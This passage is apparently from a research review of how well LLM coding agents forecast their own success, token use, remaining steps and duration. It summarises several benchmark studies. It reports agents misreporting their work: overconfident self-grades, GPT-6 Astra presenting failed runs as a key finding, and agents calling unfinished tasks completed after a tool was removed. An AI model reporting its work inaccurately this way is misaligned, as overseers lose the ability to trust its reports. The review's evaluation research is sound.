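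After the run, the reviewer saw a tidy patch, judged its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. If the name was indeed the problem, the reviewer could easily have missed it, because the patch had to contain some name and a reader who doesn't know the right one can't tell that a guess is wrong.

One case isn't enough to support the explanation, though, and the averages don't fit its simplest version. If patches generally raised confidence, the forecasts should have risen after the run. GPT's rose by three points, but Claude's fell by three and Gemini's by 22. A plausible patch could still make the forecasts worse by bringing those for bad repairs closer to those for good ones, which would lower the AUROC without changing the average. The small falls in AUROC fit that account, if they are real.

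The ban on running code probably matters too. A human reviewer who doubted the name of a setting could start the browser and see whether dark mode worked. These results come from reviewers that could only read the repair, and a reviewer that could write and run its own tests might do much better.

### Doubt during the run

The forecasts from partial records look quite different. As the run went on, confidence fell.

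| Share of the run completed | GPT: average forecast | AUROC | Gemini: average forecast | AUROC | Claude: average forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |

Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". It affected 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike, and the average forecasts for the two stayed within about five points of each other throughout, so a user could not have used the drop to identify failing runs and stop them early. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the runs that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed, so a larger drop was, if anything, a weak sign of success.

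Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, the margin of error on that figure is about 0.14 either way, so the increase could be luck.

The averages in the table reveal an error even without looking at individual runs. Each row covers the same 100 tasks, and Claude solved 27 of them. As a well-calibrated forecaster learns more, its forecasts spread out, rising for some tasks and falling for others. Its average can't move, because

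average of P(success | information at step k) = base rate, for every k

Claude's average forecast of success fell from 64% before the run to 58%, 37% and 17% during it, then rose to 61% once the reviewer had the finished patch. None of these averages was within nine points of the actual success rate, 27%.

This is also a reason to be careful with calibration scores from a single point in the run. Claude was overconfident by 31 points at the first checkpoint and 10 at the second, then underconfident by 10 at the third. Its average forecast must therefore have been correct at some moment between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, as it fell. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 by the last checkpoint, but its ability to rank the tasks stayed close to chance.

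The jump from 17% to 61% may have occurred because the two estimates were based on different material. A partial record contains error messages, false starts and an unfinished repair, even when the run is going well. A patch contains none of these, and the reviewer after the run never saw the record, so it couldn't take the agent's earlier trouble into account.

A user watching a live run would also struggle to interpret such a forecast. A forecast of 37% from Claude was ordinary halfway through a run but low a quarter of the way through, and the user can't know which point the run has reached until it ends.

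### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The ordinary review prompt asked for the probability that the patch was correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which told the reviewer its job was to find problems. The reviewer had to explore the surrounding code and report any flaws or missed cases before giving a probability.

A task from Open Library, an online book catalog, illustrates the difference. The agent had to make searches return an extra identifier for each book, and its patch added one line to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer saw that the line matched the existing ones for other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function would leave the new field out of the reply. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

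This closer look took 23.4 steps on average, up from 12.7, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. All three models became less overconfident, and their average forecasts dropped to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. The share of failed patches that received forecasts of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. That helps if accepting a bad patch is much worse than reviewing it again.

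When most patches fail and most forecasts are high, anything that lowers the forecasts will improve calibration, including a prompt that only makes the model more pessimistic. A lower average forecast therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better reviewer. A reviewer that had found the bugs would lower its forecasts more for the failed patches than for the good ones, so Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop separately for each group.

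| | Drop on successful patches | Drop on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by practically the same amount for good and bad patches, so it added no information about which were good. Correcting the estimates afterwards should therefore work at least as well. The Platt scaling described earlier reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, while the prompt reduced it only to 0.30.

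Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts considerably more on the failed patches than on the successful ones, as they would if they were detecting real failures. But neither difference is statistically significant. If the prompt had no such effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude. A larger sample could settle the question, and seems especially worthwhile for Claude. However, Claude's Brier score after looking for bugs was 0.26, worse than the 0.20 it would have earned by answering 27% every time.

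The change of prompt also affected how often the models agreed. Before the run, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In the bug-finding review, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were correct on 38% of those. All three were therefore correct on about 11% of all tasks before the run and 17% in the review. Agreement among several models can be poor evidence that a forecast is right, since models that are all overconfident will agree most of the time.

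Kaddour and colleagues combined each task's forecast from before the run with its forecast from the ordinary review, with mixed results. Using the lower of the two reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, compared with the review alone. Using the higher one gave both models their best AUROC, 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, but also their worst overconfidence. It isn't clear why the more optimistic forecast should rank tasks better. The comparison covers six methods and three models, so some of the best scores will be partly due to luck.

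### Do models favor their own patches?

Each reviewer was judging work by the same model, so favoritism might explain the inflated forecasts. To check, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, a significant difference. Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% compared with 72%.

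Both reviewers preferred GPT's patches. Some of this preference was deserved, since GPT solved 35% of the full set of tasks and Gemini solved 22%. GPT's 23-point gap as a reviewer is wider than the 13-point difference in success rates, so it may also have favored its own patches, but with 25 tasks it is hard to tell by how much.

Favoritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, because reviewers were also far too confident about the other model's work. Gemini reported the highest average confidence in the comparison, 91%, when judging patches it hadn't written.

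### Asking the agent that does the work

In all these tests the forecaster only read, but in their third experiment Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for the forecast. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes in open-source Python projects, leaving out one that caused technical trouble. They tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT 5.1 twice, with and without hidden reasoning.

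The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, a limit that rarely mattered. After every call, it received a status message with the number of calls it had used and a request to estimate its chance of resolving the issue with those it had left. The instructions stressed that accurate forecasts mattered more than fixing the bug. When the agent submitted its repair, it was told that the tests were about to run and gave one last probability.

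For most of the models, forecasts did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT 4o became much less overconfident, and it was also the weakest at the tasks.

The Sonnets' ability to rank the tasks improved over the early steps, then fell below where it started. Barkan and colleagues traced this to confidence growing quickly on tasks the model would solve and more slowly on tasks it would fail. Suppose the forecasts start at about 70% for both groups. After ten steps, they might be at 90% for the tasks it would solve and 75% for the others, which separates the groups well. After forty, they might be at 93% and 91%, which barely separates them. The best time to ask for a forecast would then be fairly early, before confidence on the tasks it would fail caught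 up.

Some of the early rise may come from how the scoring treats finished runs. When an agent submitted before using all 70 of its calls, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to the remaining steps, so that each step had a forecast for every task. The score at step 20 therefore mixes agents that have already submitted with agents still searching for the bug. Agents probably finish easy tasks sooner and with high forecasts, which alone could raise AUROC even if they couldn't tell whether a given attempt was going well. Hathidara's stricter comparison, between attempts at the same task at the same step, would remove this effect.

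The OpenAI models' forecasts mostly improved as they worked, except for those of the reasoning version of GPT 5.1. The four models that used hidden reasoning (o1, GPT 5.1, and Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5) were no better than the others at calibration or ranking, and sometimes worse. This surprised Barkan and colleagues, who had thought that training a model to reason would also teach it to notice when its work was going wrong. The Sonnets had at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning and GPT 5.1 ran at medium effort, so longer reasoning might still make a difference.

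For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the forecast made after submission ranked the tasks significantly better than the one made after the first tool call. Several Sonnet models got worse at forecasting as they worked, but recovered much of that ability when they looked back at the finished repair.

### Why did confidence rise in one experiment and fall in the other?

Readers of a partial record became less confident as the run went on. Most of the agents doing the work did not, and the Sonnets became more confident. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to identify what caused this difference.

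| | Separate reader | Working agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A record of another instance's steps | Its own history, including commands it chose to run |
| Times of asking | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | After every tool call |
| Emphasis of the prompt | Sound approach, root cause, signs of confusion | Calls used so far, chance of success with the rest |
| Tasks | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 499 from SWE-bench Verified |
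| Models | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI models from GPT 4o to GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnets |
| Average forecast during the run | Fell for all three | Rose for all Sonnets, fell a lot only for GPT 4o |

The explanations that follow are conjecture, since neither team varied one of these things while holding the others fixed.

The most obvious possible explanation is the forecaster's role. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods it compared, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action has a reason to justify it. It also cites a survey by Oh and colleagues, who observed that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's history grows. Both points fit the Sonnets, but they fit GPT 4o poorly because its confidence fell while it was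 doing the work. Commitment also can't explain why reviewers who had done none of the work were so overconfident about finished patches.

The wording may have mattered as much. In their prompt, Kaddour and colleagues told the reader to look for signs of confusion, which almost any record of debugging contains. Barkan and colleagues told their agents that 70 calls were more than the task strictly required, which might have reassured an agent that was making no progress.

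A third possibility is that agents behaved much the same in both experiments, but the experiments measured progress differently. Suppose an agent has doubts in the middle of its work and becomes confident when it has a complete repair. Measuring at fixed fractions of the run would show the doubts, because the 75% mark always comes before the end. Averaging by step number could hide them, because some agents finish at step 15 and others at step 50, and each finished agent's high forecast is carried forward to every later step. The average could then rise steadily even though each agent had wavered. This explanation would require a late jump like Claude's return from 17% to 61%, although that jump came from readers with different evidence.

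Differences in tasks and models could explain the rest. SWE-bench Pro tasks require larger changes, so their records probably show more signs of the agent struggling. No model appeared in both experiments, and even within one experiment, results for the Sonnets and GPT 4o moved in opposite directions. A clean test would ask the working agent and a fresh reader for forecasts at the same steps of the same runs, with the same wording.

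The evidence is also mixed on whether looking at the finished work helps. It helped several of Barkan and colleagues' agents but none of Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers. The most likely reason is that the working agent had been able to run the code. Its history might include a test that failed before the fix and passed after it, which someone reading only the patch couldn't know.

A steady rise or fall in average confidence is a mistake, because the share of tasks the agent will solve doesn't change while it works. Rising forecasts are probably more dangerous, because they make a failing run look better the longer it lasts. Lin and colleagues found that agents working within a budget were also slow to recognize tasks they could no longer finish.

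### Newer agents grading their own work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked more recent agents to grade what they had just built. The tasks came from ProgramBench, which gives the agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write, without internet access, a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests determine the score. The agent's own grade, from 0 to 100, represents the quality of the result, not the probability of success.

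The first round used Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. They passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average, and both overrated themselves by about 20 points. The grades they gave themselves also had little to do with how well each program had turned out, and many were near 80 regardless of the test results.

The second round used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol still gave itself grades that were too high, including some in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Opus 5 usually graded itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on each of two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

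Most of the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could come from better programs, with the grades staying about the same. This is a simpler explanation than Opus 5 having learned to grade itself more cautiously. Opus 5 passed about 97% of the tests on average, so it had little room to overestimate its score. An agent that answered 85 every time would be 20 points too high with Opus 4.8's results and 12 points too low with Opus 5's.

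The question also changed between the rounds. The older agents had to print a grade before stopping, based on their "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. The newer ones were asked in a separate message afterwards how well they had done. Being asked this after finishing may suggest to an agent that something is wrong.

The agents' grades for their own work partly reflected how well it had gone. When Opus 5 and Sol did badly at rebuilding PHP, a large and widely used programming language, both gave themselves lower grades than usual. Those grades were still about 70, but the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

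Hidden tests make this sort of error easy to measure, but much professional work has no such tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in a later round, including the two newer models in its title, and found that none met the standard for employees.

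In one task from the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

That mistake is worse than a high grade because the agent based its conclusion on the same results that suggested something had gone wrong. A reviewer who read only the write-up might have been persuaded, as the qutebrowser reviewer was by the patch.

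## Can an agent estimate how many steps and tokens remain?

Agents usually underestimate how many tokens a task will take, even when the work is their own. GPT-6 Astra spoiled its pilot experiment by setting the token limit too low for the models it was testing. Estimating is hard partly because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step, so the same text is added to the total repeatedly.

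### How the token count grows

Suppose the first step reads L tokens of instructions and task description, and every step adds g tokens to the history. The second step then reads L + g tokens, the third reads L + 2g, and step n reads L + (n − 1)g. Over the whole run,

total input = nL + g × n(n − 1)/2

With L = 10,000 and g = 2,000, a 20-step run uses 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 input tokens, and a 40-step run uses 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,960,000 input tokens. Doubling the steps multiplies the input by about 3.4.

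Small errors in the number of steps therefore become larger errors in tokens. An agent that expects 20 steps but needs 22 takes 10% more steps and reads 18% more tokens (682,000) than it planned. The agent also has to predict g, the number of tokens each step adds. If g is 3,000 instead of 2,000, it reads 770,000 tokens over the same 20 steps.

Real histories grow unevenly. In the Astropy run, Bai and colleagues found that the cost of re-reading rose smoothly, while the sudden jumps came from steps that brought in new text, such as opening a file or running tests. The timing of those steps matters as well as their size. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file at step 5 of 40, it reads the file again in each of the 35 later steps, which adds 350,000 tokens. Opening it at step 35 adds only 50,000. (This interaction between early growth and later steps is the basis of the outside predictor that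 Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built for agent costs.)

The cost in dollars grows less steeply than the token count because cached text is discounted, though the difference depends on the model and its prices. Re-reading was still the largest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that the text Kimi K3 wrote made up only 2.7% of the tokens it processed but 51% of the cost. A forecast can therefore be far off in tokens but much closer in dollars.

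### Forecasts made before the work

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each model four times on each task. Each model also made three separate forecasts per task. When forecasting, the agent had all its usual tools, so it could search the code and run the existing tests, but it had to submit a token estimate instead of a repair. The prompt included one worked example and asked for separate estimates of input and output tokens for each phase of the work.

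The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. At that correlation, a linear fit to the forecasts explains about 15% of the variation in actual use (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Input tokens were harder to predict than output tokens for every model except Kimi K2, which had the highest correlation for input, at 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the other models on both.

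Every model underestimated its token use, and the error was largest for input. Even when the actual input ran into millions of tokens, the forecasts stayed within a narrow, much lower range. The worked example might have caused this by anchoring the models on its total of about 1.27 million tokens, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without it. Only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Their underestimates got worse and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had evidently been helping.

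The agents' input forecasts may have been low because they counted the text they expected to read only once, even though they would read it again at every later step. They were told to include all tokens sent to the model, but the list of things to count covered exploring, debugging, coding and testing and didn't mention the history. Nobody has tested this explanation, though adding the growth formula to the prompt would be an easy way to do it.

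Forecasting with Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task itself. Sonnet 4.5 forecast better at about a third of the task's cost, and GPT-5.2 reached a moderate correlation at less than 6%.

Human judgments of difficulty were a weak guide too. Experts had rated how long each bug would take a professional developer, and these ratings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 with the tokens that agents used. On about 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average task rated over an hour. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the ordinary correlation for the same relationship, so the experts' ratings may have been at least as informative as the agents' forecasts, even though the experts were estimating time for human developers.

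### How much do runs of the same task differ?

No forecaster can predict the part of the cost that changes from one run to the next. Bai and colleagues report that, across thousands of combinations of task and model, the cost of two runs of the same task differed by a factor of up to 30. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

The gap between the runs that use the most and the fewest tokens widens with more repeats. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each task ten times on each version of the code, and the highest run typically read about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the lowest. Smékal ran five SWE-bench Verified tasks with Kimi K3, repeating each setting 15 times, and reports a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, which means that about two-thirds of the runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical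 amount.

These three results agree closely. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a spread of 1.34 makes the most expensive of four runs about 1.8 times the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times. But a 30-fold gap would almost never occur, so the runs that produced it must have gone wrong in some other way, perhaps by ending very early or repeating the same steps. Bai and colleagues found that in the more expensive runs of a task, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often.

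With a spread of 1.34, a forecaster who knew each task's typical token use exactly would still be wrong by more than about a fifth on half the runs. For a task that typically uses a million tokens, a calibrated 90% range would be about 620,000 to 1.6 million.

The same variation limits the correlation. If V_task is the variance between the average costs of different tasks, and V_run is the variance between runs of the same task, then a forecaster who knows every average has

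highest expected correlation = √(V_task / (V_task + V_run))

For this limit to be as low as 0.39, V_run would have to be 5.6 times V_task. Nothing in Bai and colleagues' data suggests a ratio that high. The task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest, and they averaged token counts over the four runs, which cancels much of the variation between runs. Most of the shortfall must come from the forecasts themselves.

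The limit also varies with the model and the kind of work. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three models each reviewed the same 27 proposed code changes three times. For DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, token use in one review reliably predicted token use in another review of the same change. For Qwen3.6, the variation between repeated reviews, relative to the differences between code changes, was about ten times larger than for the other two models.

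The cost of a batch of tasks varies much less than the cost of a single run. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the cost of the same 87 tasks varied by only 2.6% to 4.0% between repeats, depending on the model and harness. That is close to the 3.2% expected by chance, since a spread of 1.34 means that single runs vary by roughly 30%, and averaging 87 independent runs divides this by √87. A company that knows the average cost of its tasks can therefore budget for a large batch even if its agents can't forecast any single task. A batch of new tasks would vary more, because the tasks themselves would differ.

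For a single new task, a trial run is more informative than a guess. Smékal used four tasks to learn how the task's wording and the amount of reasoning affect cost, then predicted the average cost of a fifth task in each setting. With no information about the fifth task, the median error was 161%. One trial run costing 11 cents reduced it to 36%, and ten runs reduced it to 25%. Five tasks is a very small sample, but the result makes Sonnet 3.7's and Sonnet 4's forecasts look like especially poor value, because for the price of one forecast, the agent could have done the task twice and measured the cost.

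### Forecasts made during the run

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents do better once some of the work is behind them. They used Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3 235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, in which the agent combines several searches to answer a question, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
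- SWE-bench, the bug-fixing task, in which the agent forecasts tokens against a budget based on the median run
- Warehouse, the simulation in which the agent manages a manufacturer's orders, stock and credit

Each model completed 128 runs per environment, or 64 on SWE-bench. Lin and colleagues then replayed every run. After each step, they showed the model the limit and the amount used in each completed step, and asked it to give a range for the amount remaining or answer "impossible". A run of 31 steps yields 30 forecasts, but for the long coding runs they sampled 512 stopping points per model.

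For successful runs, Lin and colleagues scored the ranges with the rule described earlier, which gives more credit to narrower ranges that contain the true amount. The table shows how often each model completed the task and how often its ranges contained the true amount, which they call the hit rate. Warehouse has no ordinary success rate because its aim is to make as much money as possible.

| | SWE-bench: solved | Hit rate | Search-R1: solved | Hit rate | Sokoban: solved | Hit rate | Warehouse: hit rate |
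|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 75.8% | 23.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 71.1% | 36.5% | 51.6% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 39.1% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 68.0% | 21.4% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

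Most of the ranges the agents predicted did not contain the actual value. On SWE-bench, forgetting to account for re-reading can't explain the misses, because Lin and colleagues excluded reused history from the token count.

A hit rate near 100% would be the wrong standard, though. The prompt asked for the tightest range that would still contain the true amount, without naming a confidence level, and the scoring rule rewards narrower ranges at some risk of missing. If the remaining work varies as much as the total costs in Smékal's experiment, the best range for a forecaster who knows the typical amount and the spread exactly is about 0.8 to 1.25 times the typical amount. That range contains the true amount only about 55% of the time. The best hit rates in the table aren't far below 55%, but most are less than half of it.

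The hit rates are safer to compare than the average scores Lin and colleagues also report, because some of those averages are higher than the scoring rule allows. For example, Gemini's reported average on Sokoban is 0.313, but it should be at most 0.088, because only 8.8% of its ranges contained the true amount and a hit scores at most 1.

### Are good agents good estimators?

Opus solved the most tasks in all three environments that have a success rate, but it had the best hit rate only on Sokoban. GPT-5.2 had the best hit rate on SWE-bench, where it solved fewer tasks than every model except Qwen. Gemini was the best model at estimating the warehouse budgets but the worst on Sokoban.

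Lin and colleagues conclude that doing a task and estimating its cost are largely separate abilities, citing a correlation of about 0.35. They say in one passage that this figure refers to the hit rate, and in others that it refers to feasibility forecasts. The table's values give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and hit rate across the 15 model-environment pairs. The correlation is higher within each environment, at 0.54 on SWE-bench, 0.75 on Sokoban and 0.85 on Search-R1. Much of this correlation is due to Qwen, which was the weakest at the tasks and the worst or nearly the worst at estimating. Among the other four models, the correlation is positive on Sokoban and Search-R1 but strongly negative on SWE-bench. A very weak agent is probably also a poor estimator, but among strong agents, the success rate doesn't reliably indicate how well they estimate.

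The comparison also isn't quite fair, because each model forecast its own runs. Opus took 12 steps on an average SWE-bench task and Qwen took 63. Long, erratic runs are harder to predict, so a model's low hit rate may partly reflect how it works. Having every model forecast the same recorded runs would separate forecasting skill from working style, but most of the forecasts would then be about another model's work.

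The forecasts didn't reliably improve as the agents progressed. Lin and colleagues scored the feasibility forecasts by averaging two F1 scores, one for "feasible" and one for "impossible". Gemini's score on Sokoban was 40% for forecasts after the first step and 62% for forecasts at all steps. Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell from 48% to 35%.

### Why are the estimates too low?

When a range missed, the true amount was usually above it. Lin and colleagues found this optimism for every model in every environment and at every stage of the run. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, while Opus and Sonnet came closest to missing equally often in both directions. Lin and colleagues attribute the optimism to overconfidence, because weaker models tended to be more optimistic within an environment.

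A simpler mechanism would produce the same pattern if agents forecast the work in their plans without allowing for mistakes, which gives the minimum. Suppose an agent plans six steps and forecasts six, but each attempt at a step has a one-in-four chance of failing and needing to be repeated. The expected number of steps is 6/0.75 = 8. The whole plan works the first time in only 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of runs, so the forecast is too low in the other 82% and never too high. Since weaker models make more mistakes, their forecasts would be further below the true amount.

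Failed runs may add to the bias. The agent is asked how many tokens it needs to finish the task, but a failing run uses tokens without finishing it. Bai and colleagues found that their models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi K2, but less than half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. If an agent assumes it will succeed, its forecast will therefore be too low on many failed runs, by an amount that depends on how long the model keeps trying.

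### Failure recognized late

In runs that later failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had spent 60% of the budget. The share of "feasible" answers fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, where most runs lasted only a few steps, Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini identified none of the failing runs. The best result was Gemini's on Sokoban, with an F1 of 80% for detecting failure.

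In Sokoban, a late warning can be a real error. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner immediately makes the puzzle unsolvable. An agent that understood the position would answer "impossible" at the next step, with most of its budget left. Coding tasks rarely become unsolvable this way. A fifth fix may work after four have failed, so it can be reasonable for an agent to keep answering "feasible" for much longer.

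The sudden change near the end may have little to do with understanding the task. If an agent has used about 400 tokens per step and has 300 left, it can conclude from the usage figures alone that it will run out. The experiment doesn't show how many of the late warnings came from this arithmetic rather than from recognizing that the approach had failed. Replaying the same runs with a larger stated limit would help tell them apart, because warnings based on the budget should then disappear. The warnings still have some practical value, since Lin and colleagues saved tokens by stopping runs at the first "impossible".

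### Extrapolating from the work so far

A forecast from an agent is worth paying for only if it beats a simple calculation. The most obvious one assumes that the run will continue to spend at its average rate so far. If the run has spent C_k in k steps and will take T steps in total, then

estimated remainder = (C_k / k) × T − C_k

A firm that has spent $30,000 in the first three of 12 steps would spend another $90,000 if it continued at the same rate. Lin and colleagues compared this calculation with the middle of each agent's range, but only in the warehouse environment, where the number of steps is fixed in advance.

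The agents did better at forecasting how much storage they would use, especially early in the run. Their results on money were mixed, and the straight line was often just as good. The difference may arise because the simulated warehouse starts empty, and goods take between about two and five and a half steps to arrive after the agent orders them. Storage is almost empty in the first steps, so the straight line predicts that it will stay that way, but the agent knows what it has ordered and can expect the shelves to fill. Some costs, such as fixed operating expenses, recur at every step and are easier to extrapolate.

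In coding, nobody knows T in advance, so the agent would have to estimate it before using the formula. If p is the share of the work already done, the remainder is C_k × (1 − p)/p. An agent that has spent 100,000 tokens and is 10% of the way through will need another 900,000. If it believes it is 20% through, it will forecast 400,000. A similar mistake about p matters much less near the end of a run.

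A straight-line forecast underestimates a coding agent's input tokens even when the number of steps is right, because the agent reads more in later steps. In the 20-step example above, the agent reads 190,000 tokens in the first ten steps, about a third of its total. The straight line predicts another 190,000 for the last ten, but the agent reads 390,000. Applying the growth formula to the first ten steps would fix this if the history kept growing at the same rate.

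The kind of work an agent does also changes during a run. Bai and colleagues sorted the steps of Sonnet 4.5's runs into phases. On average, setting up and exploring the code took 40% of the steps, fixing took 34%, and checking and tidying up took 26%. An agent could use these averages to make a rough estimate of T. If it finishes exploring at step 12, it might expect 12/0.40 = 30 steps in all, with 18 remaining. However, the agent would need to know which phase it was in, and individual runs often return to an earlier phase. There is no published test of this method.

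### Asking for the remaining steps

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of how accurately language-model agents estimate the number of steps they have left. Barkan and colleagues told their agents how many tool calls remained but asked them only for their chance of success. Lin and colleagues' warehouse agents forecast the remaining weeks, which correspond to steps, but those runs had a fixed length.

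Progress estimates appeared earlier in research on navigation. Lin and colleagues cite two 2019 papers by Ma and colleagues, *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* and *The Regretful Agent*, whose agents used estimates of their progress to guide their search and decide when to turn back. Navigation suits this approach because the distance to the destination is a natural measure of what remains, and a task like fixing a bug has no comparable measure.

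Some newer agents state their progress as a percentage. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) has agents do this at every step, then revise the figures once they know the outcome. An example in its prompt gives estimates of 10%, 35%, 70% and 90% for the four steps of buying a computer mouse. Dividing the steps taken by each percentage gives implied totals of 10, 5.7, 4.3 and 4.4, so the first estimate is the least useful for predicting the run's length. The revised figures aren't an independent check, because the prompt includes instructions to start near 0, end near 100 on a success and generally avoid going down.

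In *DeltaTTG*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared steps and tokens as measures of remaining work. They trained a separate model to predict one or the other from recorded runs, then tested whether changes in its predictions could distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones. On new examples, the version trained on remaining tokens was right 56.9% of the time and the version trained on remaining steps 54.7%, both only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test didn't measure whether the predicted counts were accurate.

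The best evidence on whether agents know how far along they are comes from a study that divided tasks into stages. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested agents that helped simulated customers with phone and internet faults. The agents had to end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Wang and colleagues compared each label with the actual state of the customer's account and device.

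GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled more than 90% of their messages correctly before acting and 87% to 89% after finishing, but only 6% to 12% during the work. Once Wang and colleagues ignored a formatting error, GPT-6 Astra labeled all of its messages correctly during the work but only 48% after finishing. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did better during the work than after it. Some of the errors after finishing may come from the wording, because the benchmark counts handing certain customers over to a person as completing the task, while an agent could reasonably think the customer's problem was still unsolved.

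Among the five systems that did worst in the middle of the task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels there named a stage the agent had already passed. An agent that thinks it is at an earlier stage should overestimate the remaining steps, whereas the token forecasts were too low. An agent can make both errors if it loses track of what it has done but still assumes the rest will go smoothly. The two findings also come from different tasks and mostly different models.

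An agent may judge its progress correctly and still give the wrong label. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote the task histories themselves to control when they asked for a label. Many agents left the label out or carried on with the next action instead. Stating the correct stage in the prompt did little to fix this, so much of the failure in this experiment was in reporting the stage rather than judging it. Agents could fail in the same way if a harness asked them at every step how many steps remained.

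The labels could also change without any change in progress. In another test, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Agents then reported the unfinished task as completed in 64% of cases, up from 6%. Some of them may have meant that their own part was finished. Anyone asking an agent how many steps remain therefore has to specify whether they mean the whole task or only the agent's part.

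## Can an agent estimate how long a task will take?

An agent that knew exactly how many steps and tokens remained still couldn't tell how many minutes its work would take, because it doesn't know its own speed. As Garikaparthi points out, it also can't tell how much time has passed since it began its answer. Its speed also varies, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer faster modes for the same coding models, so the same model can take quite different times to do the same task.

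### What models know about human working time

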